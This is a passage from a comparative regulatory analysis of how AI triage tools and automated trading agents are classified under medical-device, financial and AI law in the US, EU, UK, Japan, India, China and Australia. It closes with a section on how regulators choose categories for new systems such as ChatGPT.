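A home triage tool fails the third criterion because its user is the patient. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that software giving recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device, and that the older enforcement policies still apply to it. Infermedica's tool therefore qualifies as a device in both the US and the EU. The EU enforces the resulting duties, but the FDA does not enforce them for this function.

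The comparison is also less exact than Infermedica suggests, because the product it certified in the EU does more than recommend a facility. *Instructions for Use Infermedica Medical Guidance Platform* (Kuźnicka, 2024) describes software that also estimates the probability of particular conditions and can check later whether symptoms have progressed. Another example on the FDA's list covers software that turns a checklist of common symptoms into a list of possible conditions. It is debatable whether that describes an algorithm that ranks conditions by probability, and no example clearly covers following a patient's symptoms over time. The list is not exhaustive, so the FDA might tolerate these functions too. But the policy is not binding, and the FDA could withdraw it without a new law.

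### The January 2026 revisions

The FDA issued new guidance on clinical decision support on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with another version on 29 January. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The law firm Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) describes helpful clarifications but no fundamental deregulation.

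The FDA holds that software fails the third criterion if it gives a professional a specific directive, because that replaces the professional's judgement instead of supporting it. In one relaxation, the agency now says it will not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria.

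A triage tool is still more likely to be regulated as a device if it supports urgent decisions. The FDA moved most of its language on time-critical decisions from the third criterion to the fourth, and Jones Day's *Vital Signs* (2026) sees more flexibility in this. The practical gain may be small, because the FDA still holds that software meant for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion, since a professional is unlikely to have time to check its reasoning. For example, the FDA may exercise enforcement discretion for software that predicts a patient's future risk of a cardiovascular event, but it will regulate software that predicts an event within the next 24 hours.

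An app that tells a patient at home to go to an emergency department falls under enforcement discretion. But software that gives an emergency nurse urgent advice about the same patient may face the full device rules, even though the nurse is much better placed than the patient to notice a mistake.

The FDA's general wellness guidance, also revised in January, is little help to triage tools because it excludes products with alerts that recommend a specific clinical action. When a reading is outside the normal wellness range, a product such as a fitness watch may tell its wearer that seeing a professional could be helpful, but only if the message names no disease, does not call the reading abnormal and recommends no treatment. "Go to hospital" is a specific clinical action, so a triage tool has to rely on the older list of examples instead.

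### Rule 11 in the European Union

A triage tool qualifies as a medical device in the EU because it analyses one person's symptoms for a purpose such as diagnosis or prediction. Its risk class depends on Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation, which the Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, reproduces along with the official guidance. Software that provides information for diagnostic or therapeutic decisions is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and in class III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors physiological processes has its own sub-rule, and all other software is in class I.

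Applied literally, Rule 11 could put almost any triage tool in class III, because a tool that wrongly tells someone with a heart attack to rest at home could contribute to a death. The Johner Institute objects that the rule classifies software by how severe the harm could be, regardless of how likely it is. It also complains that hardly any software remains in class I, so small companies must pay for a notified body to review harmless products. The institute's clients would benefit from lighter rules, but its reading of the text seems accurate.

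The Medical Device Coordination Group's guidance softens the rule with a table that combines the patient's situation with the significance of the software's output:

| Patient's situation | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives clinical management | Software informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Non-serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

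The guidance puts triage in the middle column, along with aids to diagnosis. A triage tool for people who may have a life-threatening condition is therefore in class IIb, and one limited to milder illnesses is in class IIa. The group's 2025 revision added examples and clarifications but kept this general approach. But guidance cannot change the regulation, so a court could still apply the stricter wording of Rule 11.

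### How Infermedica's tool moved from class I to class IIb

Infermedica has sold its older Triage module since 2018 as a class I device under the EU's previous device directive, which allowed the company to certify it without a notified body. The company once planned to move its products to class IIa by May 2028. But Bushen (2025) announced that September, in *Not all AI is created equal. We've got MDR Class IIb certification*, that the Medical Guidance Platform, which combines Triage with other modules, had been certified as class IIb. The guidance table would explain the higher class, since the platform can tell users to call an ambulance.

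The evidence for the certification comes from the company, although the platform's instructions carry the four-digit number of a notified body. According to Infermedica's *Regulatory Compliance*, the older modules remain class I devices, and the company can sell them until the end of 2028. beudamed's *Basic UDI-DI*, a third-party copy of an EU device register entry, also lists Infermedica Triage in class I with no certificate. Infermedica can therefore sell two versions of its triage software in the EU in different classes, because one entered the market under an older law.

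Class IIb required much more evidence than class I, but not a new clinical trial. Kuznicka (2025), in *How we achieved MDR IIb certification*, reports that Infermedica relied on published research, internal tests, two retrospective studies and a comparison with similar products. The company also had to set safety thresholds. A tool that sends everyone to hospital will miss few emergencies, but will overload hospitals and be of little use to patients. Infermedica used more than 10,000 test cases to find a balance.

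The prospect of heavier regulation also affected the product, and Kuznicka describes repeated decisions about which functions to leave out of the certification to avoid it. Infermedica sells its underlying engine without an interface, and clients who build products on it must decide for themselves whether those products are devices and, if so, obtain the certificates.

### The Hamburg ruling on a dermatology app

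Makers initially classify their own products, and there is no notified body to correct a maker that wrongly chooses class I. One maker chose class I for an app that let users send photographs of a skin problem and answers to a questionnaire to a dermatologist, who assessed them remotely. A competitor applied for an injunction, and in February 2024 the Hanseatic Higher Regional Court, an appeal court in Hamburg, held that the app belonged at least in class IIa.

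The court read Rule 11 broadly. It held that the rule covered the app because the dermatologist used the app's information to make a diagnosis, even though the app made no diagnosis itself. On this reading, a triage tool that analyses symptoms and ranks possible causes could hardly stay in class I. The judgment came in preliminary proceedings and does not bind courts elsewhere in the EU, but it shows that rivals, as well as the authorities, can challenge a company's low classification.

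### The UK, Australia and China

The UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, covers symptom checkers in an appendix to *Medical device stand-alone software including apps (including IVDMDs)*. Software that only directs users to suitable care, such as a family doctor or an emergency department, is unlikely to be a device, but software that selects the conditions matching a user's symptoms, or indicates how likely each one is, may be. An app that lists every matching condition alphabetically is unlikely to be a device, but it may become one if it puts the most likely condition first.

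A symptom checker that qualifies as a medical device is in class I unless it "allows direct diagnosis", which puts it in class IIa. According to the MHRA, software meets that test if it provides the diagnosis itself, if it provides decisive information for one, or if its maker claims that it performs or supports a clinician's diagnostic work. The UK guidance is stricter for products aimed at the public, where even an indicative diagnosis may be enough, whereas the FDA's enforcement policy can be more lenient for such products.

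Infermedica does not need to rely on the lighter UK classes because the UK accepts devices with EU certificates until at least 2028, as do Switzerland, Turkey and Brazil. The company has registered its platform with the MHRA.

In Australia, the class of diagnostic software depends on the disease and on who receives the result. Software that diagnoses or screens for a condition is in class III if the condition could kill someone without urgent treatment and the result goes directly to the patient. If the result goes to a health professional who makes the diagnosis, the software is in class IIb. Infermedica has begun registering its platform with the Therapeutic Goods Administration, the Australian regulator. Until it finishes, clients who want to use the full product there must register it themselves. The company expects its products to be in class II or III in Canada and has no immediate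 plans to seek certification there.

Zhang, Li and colleagues, in *A decade of review in global regulation and research of artificial intelligence*, describe Chinese guidelines from 2021 that define AI medical devices as products that use AI for medical purposes on the basis of "medical device data". This term covers data that medical devices produce, such as scans and electrocardiograms. The guidelines treat a patient's own description of symptoms as a different kind of data, so a triage chatbot that analyses only what users type is probably not a device in China. Zhang and colleagues report that most AI software for assisting diagnosis that does qualify is in class III, the highest, with a few products in class II and generally none in class I.

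### A second classification under the EU's AI Act

A triage tool that uses AI can be high-risk under the AI Act on two separate grounds. One is that devices needing a notified body are automatically high-risk, which Infermedica says applies to its products. This ground does not cover class I tools, so a company's duties under both medical device law and the AI Act depend on whether its tool is in class I or class IIa.

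The other ground is the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes systems that triage patients in emergency healthcare and software that ranks emergency calls or dispatches ambulances. A tool can be on this list without being a medical device. In that case, the provider usually assesses its own system without a notified body.

Software that decides which patients an emergency department sees first clearly belongs on the list. A home symptom checker is harder to classify. Infermedica's instructions say that its platform should not be used in emergencies, including for chest pain, yet two of the platform's five recommendations are to call an ambulance and to go to an emergency department. The company could argue that the platform's declared purpose keeps it off the list, but a regulator could reply that separating emergencies from other cases is emergency triage.

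The Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 amendment, delayed the duties for devices to August 2028 and those for listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A triage tool that is high-risk on both grounds might have to comply by the December 2027 deadline.

Further changes may come before then. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the Medical Device Regulation, partly to place more low-risk software in the lower classes under Rule 11. The proposal would also stop the AI Act's high-risk requirements from applying directly to medical devices and instead let the Commission add AI requirements through device law where needed. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which must both agree, were still considering it in 2026.

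Industry has lobbied over the new wording of Rule 11. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2602170011*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, proposes basing the class on both the significance of the software's output and the patient's situation. This resembles the table in the existing guidance but would be legally binding. According to the submission, the reform could become a "paper tiger" for medical software without such a correction.

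### Example: a chatbot sends a user with chest pain to hospital

Suppose a company sells an AI chatbot to help the public decide where to seek care. A user types that their chest has felt tight for an hour. The chatbot asks a few questions about symptoms, then replies, "Go to the nearest emergency department now." It doesn't name a condition, and it analyses only what the user has typed.

| Law or guidance | Probable category and class | A change that would move it |
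|---|---|---|
| United States, device law | Medical device under enforcement discretion | Adding "Take this medicine first" could bring the ordinary device rules into play |
| United Kingdom, device guidance | Not a medical device | Adding "This is probably a heart attack" could make it a class IIa device |
| EU, Medical Device Regulation | Medical device, class IIb | Replying "You are having a heart attack" could move it to class III |
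| EU, AI Act | High-risk system | Giving everyone the same general advice could remove it from the high-risk tier |
| Australia, device law | Medical device, possibly class III | Sending the result to a doctor to make the diagnosis could move it to class IIb |
| China, 2021 guidelines | Not a medical device | Analysing an electrocardiogram could make it a class III device |

US rules allow the most extra medical detail. If the chatbot also listed a heart attack, a strained muscle and acid reflux as possible causes, it could fit the FDA's example of a symptom checklist. The same list could make the chatbot a medical device in the UK, especially if the heart attack came first.

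In the EU, the chatbot's maker would have to remove the analysis of users' answers for it to stop counting as a medical device. A page that tells anyone with chest pain to call an ambulance is general information, and it does nothing with an individual's data. Without the analysis, the chatbot would be much less useful, because it could no longer tell a user who needs an ambulance from one who can wait until morning.

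In China, changing the wording would make little difference as long as the chatbot relies on typed symptoms. A version that read the user's heart rhythm from a medical sensor would probably go straight from not being regulated as a device to being in the highest device class.

The Australian entry is the least certain. A company could argue that advice to go to hospital is neither a diagnosis nor screening for a disease. The regulator could answer that the chatbot must have screened for something dangerous in order to give that advice.

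### ChatGPT Health

The same reply about chest pain could come from ChatGPT, which OpenAI offers as a general assistant rather than a triage tool. OpenAI says more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT health questions every week. In January 2026 the company launched ChatGPT Health, a separate section of the chatbot for such questions. heise online's *ChatGPT Health* reports that this section can use data from Apple Health and fitness apps and, in the United States, from electronic patient records. It can explain test results, help users prepare for appointments, and suggest diets and exercise routines.

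OpenAI first offered ChatGPT Health to a small group of users from a waiting list and excluded the EU, Switzerland and Great Britain. Pye (2026), in *ChatGPT Health likely to be regulated as 'medical device' in the UK*, reported on 16 January that OpenAI said people in the UK and EU would not get access until it had worked through additional compliance measures. Device law may be only part of the reason, as heise online also points to the GDPR's strict conditions for processing health data and to the AI Act.

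OpenAI's announcement stated that ChatGPT Health was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", wording that looks designed to keep it out of the device category. The FDA's commissioner, Makary, has shown little wish to regulate it as a device. When the FDA issued its January guidance, he said that companies could offer software that simply provides information without FDA regulation. The guidance is less permissive, because it treats software that gives patients recommendations about their own care as a device.

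Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* that OpenAI's disclaimer should not settle whether ChatGPT Health is a medical device. The FDA can consider both a product's design and what its maker knows about how customers use it. OpenAI knows that people ask ChatGPT about their symptoms. Martin and Peile say that if OpenAI does not stop people from using ChatGPT Health for a diagnosis, the FDA should treat diagnosis as an intended use.

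Even if ChatGPT Health is a medical device, the FDA would not necessarily have to review it. Under its policy of enforcement discretion, the agency already chooses not to enforce device requirements for some software that gives advice on symptoms. The policy's listed examples do not include explaining a patient's laboratory results, so the FDA would have to decide whether to tolerate that function or require authorisation for it. In the EU, software intended to interpret test results for a diagnosis would be in class IIa or higher, and OpenAI would need a certificate from a notified body before launching it.

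## Is an automated trading agent regulated as a firm, an adviser or a way of placing orders?

An automated trading agent is software that decides on and places financial orders with little or no human action on each one. It can fall under several legal categories at once because financial law treats advising a client, managing a client's money and sending orders to a market as separate activities. For automated orders, the EU mainly regulates the firm, Japan the high-speed trader, India the individual algorithm and China the trading account. The United States regulates advisers, brokers and some of the people who design algorithms. In 2026, several US platforms began letting ordinary customers connect general AI agents to their brokerage accounts, but none of these jurisdictions has a category made for such agents.

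### Three activities

A trading agent that manages someone's savings does three things. It predicts, for example, that a carmaker's shares will fall after a factory fire. It applies that prediction to a client by either advising them to sell or deciding to sell for them. Then it sends an order that specifies a price, a quantity and a time.

Different people used to do these jobs, and each job can cause a different kind of harm. A columnist who is wrong about the carmaker misleads readers, but they make their own decisions. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that the publisher of an investment newsletter did not have to register as an adviser, because the newsletter gave everyone the same impersonal advice. A personal adviser or portfolio manager has more influence over a client and may earn more by recommending a worse product. Lawmakers therefore usually require them to hold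 a licence and consider the client's interests.

An order can harm people who have never dealt with the sender. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the US broker Knight Capital sent more than four million orders while processing 212 customer orders. Knight lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes, although nobody had received bad advice. Rules on sending orders are meant to prevent such accidents. They mostly don't cover whether a trade is wise, so an agent could put a pensioner's savings into a single risky share without breaking any of them.

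In a March 2025 report, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the global body of securities regulators, listed automated advice, algorithmic trading, investment research and market sentiment analysis as separate ways firms use AI. An agent that reads the news and trades on it combines all four.

### The EU: the firm engaged in algorithmic trading

The EU's main law on investment services, MiFID II, defines algorithmic trading by what the software does. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026) explains that the definition covers trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of an order, such as whether to place it, its timing, its price or its quantity. It doesn't cover software that only routes orders to an exchange or processes trades afterwards. The definition applies whether the algorithm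 is a language model or a short list of fixed rules.

The duties fall on the investment firm. It must notify its national regulator and the exchange that it trades by algorithm. Regulators can ask it to describe its strategies, but they do not approve each algorithm. A technical standard, RTS 6, requires the firm to test its algorithms before use, monitor them in real time, review its systems every year and be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once.

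The standard also requires checks on each order before it reaches the market. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* lists maximum order sizes, limits on the number of messages, and price collars, which block orders too far from the market price. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) published the briefing in February 2026 because national regulators supervised these controls differently. ESMA expects even firms that do not trade by algorithm to have controls against mistaken orders. The law firm Macfarlanes says in *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence* that ESMA interprets "algorithmic trading" broadly.

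MiFID II separates investment advice, which is a personal recommendation about particular transactions, from portfolio management, in which the firm makes decisions at its own discretion under a client's mandate. Both services require authorisation. The firm must also check that its recommendations or decisions suit the client's knowledge, finances and goals, and under EU rules, using an automated system does not reduce this responsibility. A company whose software manages clients' portfolios and determines the orders therefore has one set of duties to its clients and another to the market.

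The AI Act adds little regulation of trading agents, because its list of high-risk uses does not include trading or investment advice. The financial uses it does list are credit scoring of individuals, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. An agent that could lose someone's life savings is therefore normally in a lower tier than a class IIa triage tool, though the Act's rules on transparency and general-purpose models can still apply. The European Commission can add uses to the list, but only within areas already on it. The closest area is access to essential private services, and a share-trading account is not obviously an essential service.

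### The United States: the adviser, the broker and the designer

US securities law has no single category for algorithmic trading. It places duties on several participants instead.

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers anyone in the business of advising others about securities for compensation. Companies that offer automated portfolio management, often called robo-advisers, generally register as investment advisers with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or a state. A registered adviser owes its clients a fiduciary duty, which means it must act in their best interest and disclose its conflicts of interest. Brokers owe retail customers a related duty under Regulation Best Interest when they make a recommendation, but not when they only carry out a customer's order.

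The SEC's Market Access Rule, adopted in 2010, requires a broker with access to an exchange to have controls that block orders that exceed preset credit limits or look like mistakes. The broker must generally keep direct and exclusive control over these checks, even when a customer's software generates the order. Knight Capital was the first firm the SEC penalised under the rule.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers under the SEC's supervision, also registers people. Since 2017, anyone who works for or is otherwise associated with a member brokerage has had to pass an exam and register as a securities trader if they are primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic trading strategy. The same applies to anyone there who supervises that work day to day. The rule makes these people answerable for the algorithm,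 but it does not require registration from an engineer at an AI company who trains a general model that customers later use for trading.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures and other derivatives under a different statute. A company whose agent trades both shares and futures for clients may therefore need to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission as an investment adviser and with the CFTC as a commodity trading advisor.

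### Japan: the high-speed trader

Japan has required high-speed traders to register since April 2018. Its Financial Instruments and Exchange Act defines high-speed trading by two main conditions. A computer makes the trading decision automatically, and the trader sends the order by a faster-than-usual method, typically from a server in or near the exchange's data centre. Registered traders must have adequate systems and tell the regulator what kind of strategy they use. Foreign traders also need a representative in Japan. Brokers may not accept high-speed orders from unregistered traders.

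An AI agent that reads the news and sends orders through an ordinary brokerage app meets the first condition but not the second. The agent might take several seconds to interpret an article, and a high-speed trader could send thousands of orders in that time. The agent would fall outside this category no matter how much money it controlled.

Japan requires separate registrations for investment advice and discretionary management. Under guidelines from its Financial Services Agency, selling investment analysis software that anyone can freely buy does not normally count as an advisory business, but the seller may need to register if the buyer depends on the seller for continuing data or support. The software exception suits a program that someone buys once and runs at home. The supplier of a cloud-based AI agent would find it harder to qualify, because the agent stops working when the subscription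 ends.

### India: the algorithm

India comes closest to regulating the algorithm itself. Its securities regulator, SEBI, issued a framework for retail algorithmic trading in February 2025, and Business Standard reported that the full framework would apply to all brokers from 1 April 2026. Stock exchanges register the algorithms that vendors offer to retail customers. According to Angel One's *SEBI Algo Trading Rules*, every order from an algorithm must also carry an identifier assigned by the exchange, which lets the exchange trace a problem to its source.

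The rules divide algorithms into two types, which the Indian broker Zerodha describes in *Explaining the latest SEBI algo trading regulations*. A "white box" algorithm uses disclosed logic that is easy to replicate, such as "buy when the price rises above its 50-day average". Once the exchange has registered it, any trader can use it. A "black box" algorithm uses logic that its user does not know. Its provider needs a research analyst licence from SEBI, must keep a published report on the strategy and must tell the exchange about any change before customers receive it.

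An agent built on a large language model is almost certainly a black box, since even its developer cannot fully explain why it chose one share over another. The reporting duty is hard to apply to such an agent. A provider can describe a fixed-rule strategy in a few pages, but a language model may trade differently after a routine update or when a customer rephrases an instruction. It is unclear whether either would count as a change in the strategy.

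Brokers carry much of the responsibility. TaxTMI, an Indian legal website, summarises the framework as making the broker the principal and the algorithm vendor its agent, so a broker cannot easily disclaim responsibility for a vendor's product. Customers who write their own algorithms have lighter duties and need to register an algorithm only if it exceeds a threshold that the exchanges initially set at ten orders per second.

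### China: the account

China regulates what it calls programme trading, in which a computer program automatically generates or places orders. The China Securities Regulatory Commission's rules took effect in October 2024, and more detailed stock exchange rules followed in July 2025. Similar rules for futures have applied since October 2025.

Investors must report before they trade. A broker's customer gives the broker details of the account, the money in it, the type of strategy and the software, and the broker checks the report and passes it to the exchange. Accounts that place and cancel at least 300 orders in a second, or 20,000 in a day, count as high-frequency and are supervised more closely. The reports let the authorities see which accounts trade by program and what kind of strategy each uses, without having to approve the software.

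China is stricter about who may make decisions for a client. Its Securities Law bars brokers, in their brokerage business, from accepting full authority from a customer to choose which securities to trade, in what quantity and at what price. Investment advice requires a licence, and licensed advisory firms may not trade on a client's behalf. Joint asset management rules from 2018 also require financial institutions that manage assets with AI to report the model's main parameters and the main logic of its asset allocation. Chinese regulators therefore look more closely at the model when a firm manages other people's money than when an investor automates their own trading.

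### Regulation AT and the fight over source code

In December 2015 the CFTC tried to regulate both traders and their algorithms more directly by proposing Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT, for US futures exchanges. The proposal would have required trading firms, brokers and exchanges to have controls to limit the damage from a faulty algorithm. Davis Polk's *CFTC Withdraws Reg AT Proposal* describes two further requirements that proved controversial. Firms that traded by algorithm through a direct electronic connection to an exchange would have had to register as "AT Persons", and firms with algorithms would have had to keep their source code in a repository open to CFTC staff.

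Access to source code would have let investigators see what an algorithm was supposed to do, instead of inferring it from millions of orders. But trading firms regard their code as their most valuable secret, and many feared a leak. They also objected that the CFTC could read it without a subpoena, a legal demand that a firm can challenge in court. In November 2016 the CFTC proposed a compromise. Only firms that traded large volumes would have had to register. Requests for source code would still not have required a subpoena, but the commissioners would have had to authorise each one.

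Industry commenters called the compromise too prescriptive and asked for broad principles instead, according to the CFTC (2020). The agency withdrew the whole proposal in June 2020 by three votes to two. In its notice, *Regulation Automated Trading* (2020), it said it would not require additional classes of market participants to register, or compel firms to hand over source code without a subpoena.

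On the same day, the CFTC voted four to one to propose three "Electronic Trading Risk Principles". FIA, a futures industry trade association, reported in *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020) that the principles were addressed to exchanges. The CFTC adopted them that December. They require exchanges to have rules to prevent and detect disruptions from electronic trading, to apply controls to orders before they are executed, and to report significant disruptions to the CFTC. The CFTC thus gave up a new category for traders and placed the duty on exchanges, which it already regulated.

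Regulation AT would have done little about the agents now on sale to retail customers. It covered futures rather than shares, and its new registration category was for traders with direct connections to an exchange, which customers of ordinary brokers do not have. But it would have given US regulators experience of examining trading software. A source code rule would have been awkward to apply to AI, because a language model's source code reveals little about how it will trade. Its behaviour comes mostly from billions of numerical parameters learned in training.

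### The SEC's proposal on predictive data analytics

On 26 July 2023 the SEC proposed rules on conflicts of interest between firms and their customers, covering brokers and investment advisers that use predictive data analytics, including AI, in their dealings with investors. According to Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025), the aim was to stop firms from using such technology to influence investors' behaviour to benefit themselves at investors' expense. For example, a trading app might learn which notifications make a customer trade more often, which earns the broker money but usually hurts the customer's returns.

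Brokers and advisers usually deal with conflicts of interest partly by disclosing them, but the proposal would have required firms to "eliminate or neutralize" certain conflicts, according to Stinson's *SEC Withdraws Proposed Rules Affecting Investment Advisers, Funds and Broker-Dealers*. Its very broad definition of the technology, quoted in *SEC Withdraws Several Proposed Regulations*, covered any "analytical, technological, or computational function", as well as algorithms, models and similar methods. Critics said this could include an ordinary spreadsheet.

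The SEC withdrew the proposal on 12 June 2025, along with 13 others. Its notice, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), says the SEC does not intend to issue final rules and would have to publish a new proposal if it returned to the subject.

The SEC's proposed rules would have covered an agent that a broker or adviser used to manage a customer's account, because they counted exercising discretion over an account as an interaction with the investor. They would probably not have covered an agent that the customer got elsewhere, since the duties applied to technology that the broker or adviser used. But the SEC would have had to decide whether a broker or adviser that let an outside agent connect to an account was using that agent.

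### The agents already on sale

This question became practical in 2026, when several financial companies began offering agentic trading. Robinhood, a US broker popular with small investors, launched Agentic Trading for shares on 27 May and later added options and cryptocurrency. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) dates the launch of similar products to 31 March for the broker Public and 11 June for the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The financial company SoFi followed in late June.

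Robinhood's customers choose an AI agent made by another company and connect it through Robinhood's server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface between AI models and other software. Bloomberg Law's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026) reports that the agent works in a separate account and can use only the money the customer puts there. A customer can ask it to build a diversified portfolio or adjust existing holdings. Robinhood also lets customers preview some trades, monitor the agent's activity and disconnect it instantly. However, Robinhood does not supervise or audit the agents and says customers are responsible for monitoring their accounts, according to Pulse 2.0's *Robinhood Launches Agentic Trading And AI Credit Card*.

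Seven Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee questioned this arrangement in a letter to the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, on 23 June. Foster and Sherman (2026), who led the letter, asked when an AI agent or its developer would have to register as a broker, dealer or investment adviser, and whether a customer's use of an outside agent reduces the broker's own obligations. They also urged the SEC to revisit the issues in its abandoned 2023 proposal and requested answers by 31 July. The personal blog elmerdata.ai had found no public reply by mid-August, though agencies often answer such letters late or privately.

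Atkins had given a partial answer in a May speech, *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*. He rejected the idea that AI needs an entirely new regulatory regime and said that firms remain responsible for the results of "the tools that they deploy". This principle works well for a robo-adviser but helps much less with Robinhood's product, because Robinhood can say that the customer deployed the agent. Atkins also said that software does not always fit neatly into the SEC's existing categories, but he was talking about trading on blockchains. He proposed reconsidering the definitions of exchange, broker and dealer for that trading, and made no such proposal for AI agents. The SEC later scheduled a roundtable on AI for 9 November, which Alois (2026), in *SEC And AI*, said would cover how market participants use the technology and its risks and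 costs.

FINRA has been more specific about agents, though it has not created new rules for them. In January 2026 it published *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, which gives observations on how its member firms use AI agents and states that FINRA's rules are meant to be technology neutral and continue to apply. Orrick's *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services* (2026) lists, among other risks, that an agent may act beyond its intended authority.

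FINRA's oversight report for 2027, published on 7 December 2026, suggests safeguards for brokerages' use of agents, including detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down and no access to systems for trading, payments or changing accounts (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). The suggestions seem to cover only the agents that brokerages themselves use. A brokerage that follows them would keep its own agents away from trading systems but might still let customers connect agents that it has never examined.

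Other regulators have relied on existing law. CFTC staff reminded firms in December 2024 that the agency's rules apply whether or not they use AI. ESMA said in May 2024 that a firm's management remains responsible for decisions made with AI tools. In the UK, which kept the EU's rules on algorithmic trading after Brexit, the Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it did not plan extra regulations for AI. SEBI amended its rules in 2025 to make regulated firms solely responsible for the output of the AI tools they use, including tools they buy from others. All four regulators assume that a regulated firm is using the AI.

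### Example: an agent trades a retail customer's account

Suppose a customer puts $5,000 in a separate brokerage account and tells an AI agent to read the news each morning and grow the money. One day the agent reads about a factory fire, sells the account's shares in a carmaker and buys shares in a rival. The customer is asleep and approves neither trade.

The legal result depends heavily on who supplied the agent. A licensed financial firm may have designed it and offer it as a service, or the customer may subscribe to a general AI assistant from a technology company with no financial licence and connect it to their trading account.

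| Jurisdiction | A financial firm supplies the agent | The customer connects a general agent |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Portfolio management, plus the rules on algorithmic trading | Broker must have controls against mistaken orders; developer's status unclear |
| United States | Investment adviser, plus market access controls on orders | Market access controls still apply; developer's status unclear |
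| Japan | Investment management business; not high-speed trading | Not high-speed trading; developer may need to register |
| India | Registered black box algorithm; possibly portfolio management | Possibly the customer's own algorithm, with no registration at a low order rate |
| China | Licensed asset management; a broker cannot take full discretion | Customer reports the account; developer may need a licence |

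When a financial firm supplies the agent, the categories fit fairly well in the EU, the United States and Japan. The firm makes decisions for a client, so the law treats it much like a human portfolio manager. The fit is less certain in India, where a research analyst normally publishes research and does not take charge of a client's account. Portfolio managers there must require a minimum investment of 5 million rupees, more than ten times what this customer has. If SEBI decided that the agent was managing a portfolio, the firm could not offer it to this customer.

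The general agent is harder to classify. In the United States, its developer could argue that it sells a general assistant and is not in the business of advising on securities. A regulator could reply that the agent chose particular shares for a particular person and that the developer charges for the service. The *Lowe* decision does not help the developer much, because the agent's choice was personal. But treating the developer as an adviser would also be awkward, because it may not know that the customer is using the agent to trade and has probably never asked about the customer's income or tolerance for risk.

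MiFID II raises a similar difficulty in the EU. Portfolio management requires a mandate from a client, and the customer's instruction to "grow the money" looks like one. The developer could say that it supplied software and accepted no mandate. The customer does not need authorisation to trade their own savings in this way. The broker can say that it only carried out the order, and for ordinary listed shares it need not check whether an order the customer initiated is suitable. There may therefore be nobody with a duty to ask whether the trade was sensible for this customer, although a human portfolio manager making the same trade would have had to.

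In India, the agent's classification may depend on who the exchange thinks created the algorithm. If the technology company provided it, the agent is an unregistered black box and the broker should not accept its orders. If the customer created it by writing the instruction, it is the customer's own algorithm, and two orders a day is far below the rate that requires registration. SEBI wrote the lighter rule for investors who can program. Typing one sentence into a chatbot takes much less work than programming, but the customer has arguably still decided what the program should do.

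China's account report works better here because it does not require anyone to identify the algorithm's author. The customer tells the broker that a program trades the account and which software it uses. But the customer must also report a type of strategy, and an agent with an instruction as broad as "grow the money" may not have a settled one, since it might buy shares for the long term one month and trade on rumours the next.

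No category deals well with many such agents acting together. Foster and Sherman warn that agents trained on similar data could make the same trades at the same time and so increase volatility. Suppose 100,000 customers use the same model and each account places one order a minute after some alarming news. Together they would send almost 1,700 orders a second, but each account would be far below India's limit of ten orders a second and China's high-frequency threshold of 300, and none would be a high-speed trader in Japan. Every order could also pass its broker's checks on size and price. India's order tags might reveal the pattern if all the accounts shared an identifier, but not if the exchange treated each customer's agent as a separate algorithm.

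## How does a regulator settle on a category for a new kind of system?

Regulators rarely invent a category for a new system. Usually some event draws their attention to it. They then look for a law they already enforce, compare the system with something that law covers, and interpret the law's definitions to see whether the system fits. If it doesn't, legislators may redraft the definition. The first decision then guides later ones. The European Commission followed most of this sequence with ChatGPT, which it designated a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. By then, lawyers had been arguing for three years about whether a chatbot that writes its own answers can be a search engine.

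### From a trigger to a precedent

An injury, a lawsuit or a user count can prompt officials to classify a system. The deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine led lawmakers to regulate companion chatbots, while a competitor's request for an injunction brought the dermatology app before the court in Hamburg. For ChatGPT, the trigger was a user count that EU law required OpenAI to publish. The trigger influences which harm officials have in mind when they start looking for a law. A suicide makes them think of safety and mental health, a very high user count of the service's influence on society.

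Officials then look through existing statutes, usually starting with those their own agency enforces. Italy's data protection authority therefore used data protection law against Replika. A medical device regulator with the same complaint would have checked the app's advertising for medical claims.

Next, officials look for an analogy. They may ask, for example, whether a robo-adviser is more like a human adviser or a calculator. The comparison makes one statute look more relevant than another, but the system must still meet the statute's definition. Often a regulator or court can interpret the existing words, as the Hamburg court did when it read Rule 11 broadly. If that leaves too much doubt, legislators can change the text, as New York did with its second definition of an AI companion and China did between the draft and final versions of its companion rules.

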